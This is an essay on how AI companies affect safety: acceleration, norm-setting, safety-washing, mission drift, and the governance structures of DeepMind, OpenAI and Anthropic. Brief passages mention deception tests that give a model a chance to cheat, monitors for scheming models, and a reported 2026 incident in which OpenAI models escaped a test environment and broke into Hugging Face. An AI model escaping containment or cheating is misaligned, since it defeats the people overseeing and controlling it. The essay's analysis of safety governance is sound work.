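In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it expected rapid progress in AI whether or not it took part. It also thought safety researchers need access to models near the frontier, because some dangers appear only in very capable models and some safety methods work only with them. To limit its effect on the pace of AI development, it generally didn't publish capabilities research. It trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

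Anthropic may have sped up AI development even before it released a model. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to launch ChatGPT in November 2022 after hearing rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. But OpenAI was already preparing GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, so the AI boom that followed might have started only a few months later without the rumours.

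Anthropic released Claude that same month and has competed openly ever since. In March 2024 it said its Claude 3 Opus model beat GPT-4 on many standard tests. Its early policy of holding back can't justify these later releases, which gave other developers a reason to move faster. Tallinn came to worry about this kind of proliferation.

Cold Takes, Karnofsky's blog, gives two arguments that could favour speeding up AI development. It may be worth accelerating AI somewhat so that a careful company ends up ahead of careless ones. And if powerful AI came later, people would have more computing power to run it, so the change might be more sudden. Karnofsky takes the first argument seriously, but his best guess is still that hype and acceleration are bad. He disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic and owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and he later joined Anthropic.

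Suppose Anthropic brought dangerous AI forward by six months. At the 2026 rate of spending, the safety field would lose about $750 million of work. Spending 1% of the founders' $112 billion pledge on AI safety in time would more than make up for this. But the lost months would be the last ones before dangerous AI arrived, when researchers would have the best models to study and probably much larger budgets. If the field were receiving $6.8 billion a year by then, as one forecast expects, the loss would be $3.4 billion, or 3% of the pledge.

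Nobody knows whether six months is the right figure. If Anthropic had never existed, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, where several of them had worked on GPT-3, and helped it build the next models faster. OpenAI would then have had more of the best researchers but one fewer serious competitor. Estimates of how much Anthropic's founding sped up AI development could therefore range from very little, if talent sets the pace, to years, if competition does.

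## How companies set norms and lose their original purpose

A company can affect AI safety by changing what others in its industry treat as normal, even if it donates no money and trains no one. The industry also changes the company, so founders who set out to make AI safer may be selling something different ten years later.

### How a company sets norms

Suppose the call-answering service starts every call by telling the caller she is talking to an AI. If the service is popular, callers get used to this, and businesses begin to expect it from other suppliers. The service's engineers may help write an industry standard, and will probably include the announcement in it. If a legislature then considers requiring the announcement, nobody can claim it's impractical, and the company can testify in favour of the law.

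Landes and Mawby argue that governments can mandate safety only once companies can buy it. One of their examples is Volvo, which they say gave away its patent on the three-point seat belt, losing market share but saving an estimated million lives.

Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, designed the belt, and Volvo began fitting it in 1959 and let other carmakers use the design. The figure of a million lives saved is Volvo's own estimate. Sharing the patent doesn't seem to have hurt Volvo much, since its reputation for safety became one of its main selling points. The United States required shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore a belt. In 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear them, other states followed, and about nine in ten Americans now do.

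Volvo supplied a seat belt that governments could require, as Landes and Mawby say, but many of the lives saved depended on the laws. Volvo had two advantages that a company selling a monitor for scheming models would lack. A seat belt protects the person who buys the car, and Volvo could show that it worked by studying 28,000 crashes in Sweden.

Frontier developers have set norms in a similar way. In September 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. Within nine months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable policies. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it, but each developer writes its own and can reduce its legal obligations by weakening it.

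Small companies can influence laws about models they will never build. In 2024 the incubator Y Combinator and more than a hundred start-ups signed a letter opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for models costing over $100 million to train. Few of the signatories could have afforded to train one, but they worried that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models that start-ups build on. The governor vetoed the bill, though much more powerful opponents had also opposed it. A founder worried about AI could sign a letter supporting such a bill, and legislators might listen to her because she runs an AI company.

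### Safety as reassurance

Companies can also use safety language to reassure buyers without reducing risk, which critics call safety-washing. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, Thibodeau lists objections he has heard to safety start-ups, including that a company that tests models does the developers' work for them and makes them look responsible.

A safety product can increase total risk even if it works. Suppose a monitor halves the chance that an AI agent does something seriously harmful in a given month. If its buyers feel safe enough to run three times as many agents, the expected number of harmful acts rises by half.

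OpenAI has used cars to make a different point from Landes and Mawby's. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki compared AI safeguards to the seat belts, better roads and traffic laws that made driving safe enough for wide use. They argued for spreading AI widely while society learns to cope with it. But people died on the roads for decades before most drivers wore seat belts, and learning that way doesn't suit a danger that might leave no chance to correct mistakes.

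AE Studio expects safety-washing to increase, and thinks people who care about safety should respond by competing in the same markets. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn hopes that companies with a genuine safety mission will set standards that influence other companies. Both ideas depend on the safety-focused companies keeping their purpose.

### How a testing company drifts

Mission drift occurs when what customers and investors pay for gradually replaces a company's founding purpose. Hobbhahn gives the example of an organisation that starts by selling safety tests to AI developers, who will pay more for capability tests and training environments.

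The change requires little new engineering. A test for deception might give a model a programming task in a simulated company, along with an opportunity to cheat, and record whether it does. The same records can show how many tasks the model completed, so the company that built the test can also sell it to an AI developer as a capability test. If the developer then uses the score as a reward, the test becomes a training environment like those Mechanize sells.

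The sales of a hypothetical testing company might develop like this.

| Year | Safety tests | Capability tests | Training tasks | Safety share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | none | none | 100% |
| 2 | $2.5 million | $3 million | none | 45% |
| 3 | $3 million | $5 million | $12 million | 15% |

By the third year, most of the staff have joined to build training tasks, and investors have bought shares expecting sales to grow from $20 million to $60 million. The company has stopped being a safety company without anyone proposing it, and going back to safety tests would mean dismissing most of its staff.

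Each step also had a plausible defence. The founders can truthfully say that they now do 50% more safety work than when they started. Their argument is that capability work helps an organisation grow and so increases its safety budget. Hobbhahn lists this as an example of motivated reasoning (reaching the conclusion one wants and finding the arguments afterwards), along with the argument that building monitors for ordinary failures teaches a company how to build better safety monitors. He thinks both can be true, but that it's very hard to tell when they are. He worries about this in his own case, as the head of an organisation that has just become a company.

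One can try to check the founders' defence with the earlier ratio of 250 capabilities dollars to each safety dollar. At that ratio, $17 million of capabilities work cancels out about $68,000 of safety work, while the company does $1 million more safety work than in its first year. The defence therefore seems to hold unless the company's tests and training tasks speed up AI about 15 times as much per dollar as average capabilities spending, which is possible for work like this. Nobody can measure that multiple, so founders who want to keep selling can always choose an estimate that justifies it.

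A company can also drift into work that is harmless but irrelevant to AI safety. In another of Hobbhahn's examples, a safety company finds that AI developers are too small a market, so it starts selling to ordinary businesses, and what it learns there no longer applies to advanced AI.

His remedy is for people who care about the mission to run such companies. That should help, since they will at least notice the question. But they also know the safety arguments best, so they are best able to construct a safety argument for a decision they want to make anyway.

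### When drift is an improvement

Landes and Mawby reply that non-profits drift too. Researchers chase prestigious publications, try to please grantmakers and expand their own influence, and can spend years on the wrong problem without anyone noticing. But a company with no customers soon learns that something is wrong. Landes and Mawby therefore call mission drift "often a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was a bad idea.

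They are right that charitable status doesn't protect an organization's original purpose. Mechanize's founders came from a non-profit, and OpenAI began as one. But what a company learns from falling sales is that customers don't want its product, which may have little to do with whether the product makes AI safer. Judged by sales, the hypothetical testing company is very successful, having grown tenfold in two years.

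Customers correct a company's bad plan best when it harms them. Scientists will stop using a research assistant that invents sources, so its makers will have to improve it. If a product harms people who don't buy it, they can't pressure the company this way.

One commenter on the BlueDot essay objected that safety companies almost inevitably end up making things worse. The essay's defender replied that he didn't know of enough examples to treat this as an established pattern. His reply is fair, because few of these companies are old enough to have moved far from their original purpose, and most of the well-documented cases involve frontier developers.

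### Charters and voting shares

Founders who foresee their company drifting from its original purpose can choose a legal structure that makes this harder. Many choose the public benefit corporation, as Elicit and Apollo did.

In Delaware, where most large American start-ups register, only shareholders, not customers or people the company has harmed, can sue directors for failing to weigh the company's public purpose against profit. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of shares if that is less. Shareholders can also normally vote to remove the purpose from the charter. This legal form therefore gives directors who want to put the purpose first a defence against shareholders who would rather have the money, but it does very little to constrain directors who don't want to.

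A company can also drop its benefit corporation status quietly. Elon Musk's AI company xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change more than a year later.

Founders can instead keep control through shares with extra votes. A founder who owns 19% of her company after several funding rounds has 70% of the votes if each of her shares carries ten votes and everyone else's carry one. Investors then can't replace the directors or force a sale against her wishes. They can still refuse to put in more money, which gives them the same power if the company is losing $400,000 a month.

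Founder control protects a company's purpose from investors but makes it depend entirely on the founder, who may change her mind, die or talk herself into selling training tasks. Liang controlled High-Flyer, so he could spend its profits on becoming a frontier developer.

### DeepMind's promises from Google

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, they tried to protect its purpose by having Google agree to set up an ethics board. DeepMind co-founder and chief executive Demis Hassabis has said the agreement also barred any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology.

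The ethics board was so secret that outsiders could not tell whether it did anything. The Guardian asked repeatedly who its members were, what they discussed and whether they had met. The only on-the-record answer came from Hassabis, who said in January 2016 that the board had convened, was "progressing very well" and was confidential because it was internal.

DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. They considered a legal structure used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Instead, an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

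The promise about military use lasted longer. In 2018 DeepMind pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. In February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

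Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, spent months trying to stop the Pentagon deal. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes sending Hassabis a 25-page counter-proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never answered Turner. Turner also urged Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign, and guesses that Dean didn't. About 600 employees signed a letter against classified military work. Google signed the deal anyway, and Turner left in June.

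Turner is a party to this dispute, and his claim that the deal contains no restrictions on killer robots or mass surveillance seems too strong. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight. But the article says Google can't veto the government's lawful operational decisions, so Google has little power to enforce those limits.

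Hassabis told his biographer that he first wanted a guarantee of safety that didn't depend on trust, but decided instead to build real trust and have a say in decisions. Turner replies that having a say produced no binding safeguards when it mattered, though he concedes that it may have prevented something worse. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) that the mission hadn't changed and that DeepMind must work with "absolute intention and velocity". DeepMind was under pressure to move quickly because a major Gemini model was months late and several top researchers had left for competitors, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

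Founders will find it hard to enforce a promise made by the company that buys theirs, because once the sale closes they work for the buyer and depend on it for salaries and computing. They would have to sue their own employer, and the people the promise was meant to protect have no part in the contract. Founders can make the promise stronger by giving somebody else the right to enforce it. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the agreement gave a separate board authority over the brand's social mission. The board has since been able to take Unilever to court more than once, though it hasn't always got its way.

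### OpenAI's profit cap and its non-profit owner

OpenAI was still mainly a non-profit when it decided it needed billions of dollars for computing. To raise the money, it created what OpenAI (2019) called a capped-profit company, which let investors and employees earn a limited return and gave everything above the limit to the non-profit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money. The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a financial stake, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests and the non-profit's mission might conflict.

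The cap changed who would benefit from success more than it changed what the company had to do to succeed. Below the limit, investors wanted growth as much as any other investors would. A commenter in *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* believed the cap also encouraged bigger gambles. It did give the non-profit, which was in charge, a financial reason to gamble, but it made investors more cautious. Suppose one strategy has a 10% chance of turning the $10 million into $1 billion, and a riskier one has a 1% chance of turning it into $10 billion. Both are worth $100 million on average. Under the cap, the investor expects $100 million from the safer strategy and $10 million from the riskier one, while the non-profit expects nothing from the safer one and $90 million from the riskier one.

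The cap was also adjustable. According to *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they had fallen to single digits. But The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years.

In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns and became a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that all its owners now hold ordinary shares. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, had 26%, worth about $130 billion, and will get more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. That stake implies the whole company was worth about $500 billion. If OpenAI was worth $5 billion in 2019, its value had grown a hundredfold, so it removed the cap at about the time the cap might have started to limit the earliest investors'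 returns.

The non-profit's control has a more complicated record. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them had an upcoming chance to sell shares at a high price. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff or its investors' support.

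OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, spent about a year reviewing the proposal, and the non-profit kept control. The non-profit appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

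The attorneys general also got conditions that ordinary shareholders could not have obtained. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money, when they decide questions of safety and security. The non-profit's safety committee can stop a release. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, the company's senior people must report to the attorneys general every quarter, and the non-profit must give 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its powers.

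Critics doubt that this control means much, because almost the same people run both organisations. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen calls the control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that the non-profit has ever imposed its values on the company. He overlooks the attempt to dismiss Altman, though its failure supports his wider point. A year later, *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review, found that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors didn't also sit on the company's board. They are Zico Kolter of Gray Swan and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director from outside the company's board.

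Outside investors may soon have more influence. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. Bracy (2026) writes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation holds a special class of share that lets it control the board even if it sells its whole 26%. This protects its control from a takeover, but it would also let the Foundation run a company in which it no longer had any money invested.

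In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had signed OpenAI's restructuring agreement a year earlier, blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on his claim. OpenAI had called the attack a warning shot and promised stronger safeguards. If Bonta is right, having a board that may consider only the mission in safety decisions wasn't enough to change how people worked every day.

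### Anthropic's trust and its pledge to pause

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with an extra protection, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees own no shares except a special class that lets them choose directors. Under the plan Anthropic announced in 2023, they would choose one of five directors at first and a majority within about four years. They chose Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

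The trust gives the choice of directors to people who don't gain when the share price rises. But the trustees can only choose directors, who then have to run a company that needs customers and capital. The 2023 plan also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, in case it worked badly. This makes the trust's protection weakest when nearly all shareholders want to do something it is meant to prevent.

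The trust didn't prevent the largest change in Anthropic's safety commitments. The original responsible scaling policy committed Anthropic to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. The earlier policy had allowed the board to make changes after consulting the trust, so the company could drop the pledge without breaking any rule.

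A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, dangerous AI arrives at nearly the same time, and the careful developer has less influence over it. A pause helps most when the company that pauses is ahead, because the pause then delays dangerous AI. But when nobody has a significant lead, competition is closest and developers are most tempted to cut corners, so the new policy drops the promise in the situation where people most wanted it. Anthropic also decides for itself how large its lead is.

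The change matters beyond Anthropic because other developers had copied the original policy. By withdrawing its promise after two and a half years, Anthropic gave competitors a good excuse to withdraw theirs, whereas keeping it would have shown them that such a promise is practical to keep.

Around the same time, Anthropic kept another commitment by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months, and Anthropic went to court. It is hard to say how much the trust or the charter influenced Anthropic's refusal. Its leaders may simply have cared about the issue, and refusing a customer didn't require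 them to fall behind in the race.

### What carries over to narrow-AI companies

A frontier developer needs so much money that its investors and suppliers would have great influence under any legal structure. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California companies attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. AE Studio, by contrast, has no outside shareholders. A call-answering company with $10 million of venture capital falls between these extremes, and its founders can often keep control if they raise little and grow slowly.

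Narrow-AI companies also face less of the pressure that ended Anthropic's pledge. If a maker of interview software delays a product for six months to check it for bias, it may lose customers, but it won't need to worry that a competitor will build something catastrophic in the meantime.

In other ways, small start-ups are more at risk of losing their original purpose. Newspapers, regulators and hundreds of employees watch OpenAI and Google, while almost nobody would notice if a company of 30 people stopped doing safety research. The attorneys general could set conditions on OpenAI because it had begun as a charity and held charitable assets, but a start-up that was for profit from the beginning has no such supervisor. Its founders are also much more likely to sell the whole company, and any promises made in the sale could be as weak as DeepMind's.

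If a company's only connection with safety is the money it might provide, it hardly matters if the product changes, for example if a call-answering service expands into appointment booking. What matters is what the founder plans to do with her shares. She can secure part of that plan at the start by giving a charity a tenth of the company before any investor arrives. After the funding rounds in the earlier example, the charity would own 3.8% and receive about $3.8 million from a $100 million sale, even if the founder had lost interest in AI safety years before. Giving shares early is more secure than any charter because nobody has to keep a promise later. It also costs the founder more, which is probably why so few do it.

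### How an outsider could notice drift

Job adverts are one of the easiest signs of drift to check. A company advertises for the people it needs next year, so a testing company that goes from eight safety vacancies out of ten to three out of twenty is changing well before it describes itself differently. The right comparison is with the company's own original plan. A consulting firm that always meant to spend 7.5% of its sales on research hasn't drifted if it still does.

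Changes in wording are also worth following, though they prove little by themselves. In 2019 OpenAI said it would pursue its mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits, and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. Fifteen months later, in 2020, it began selling access to its GPT-3 model. Its 2025 description of its structure gives the mission without the phrase about safe AGI and says that the mission and commercial success advance together. The sales were much better evidence of drift than the missing phrase.

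Customers and donors can ask a company that sells tests whether developers may train on them, and whether it has ever published a result that a customer would have preferred to hide. If the company has a safety board, they can ask who the members are and what they have refused to allow. DeepMind wouldn't say who was on its safety board. Outsiders can also learn from departures, especially if several safety researchers leave within a few months and the company replaces them with salespeople. One resignation may only mean that somebody got a better offer.

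Founders can make this easier by saying what would count as drift before anyone can profit from denying it. The hypothetical testing company could have promised in its first year to publish its sales by type, and to ask an outside reviewer to report publicly if safety tests fell below half of sales. The review would have come in the second year, when going back would have cost the company $3 million of sales instead of $17 million.
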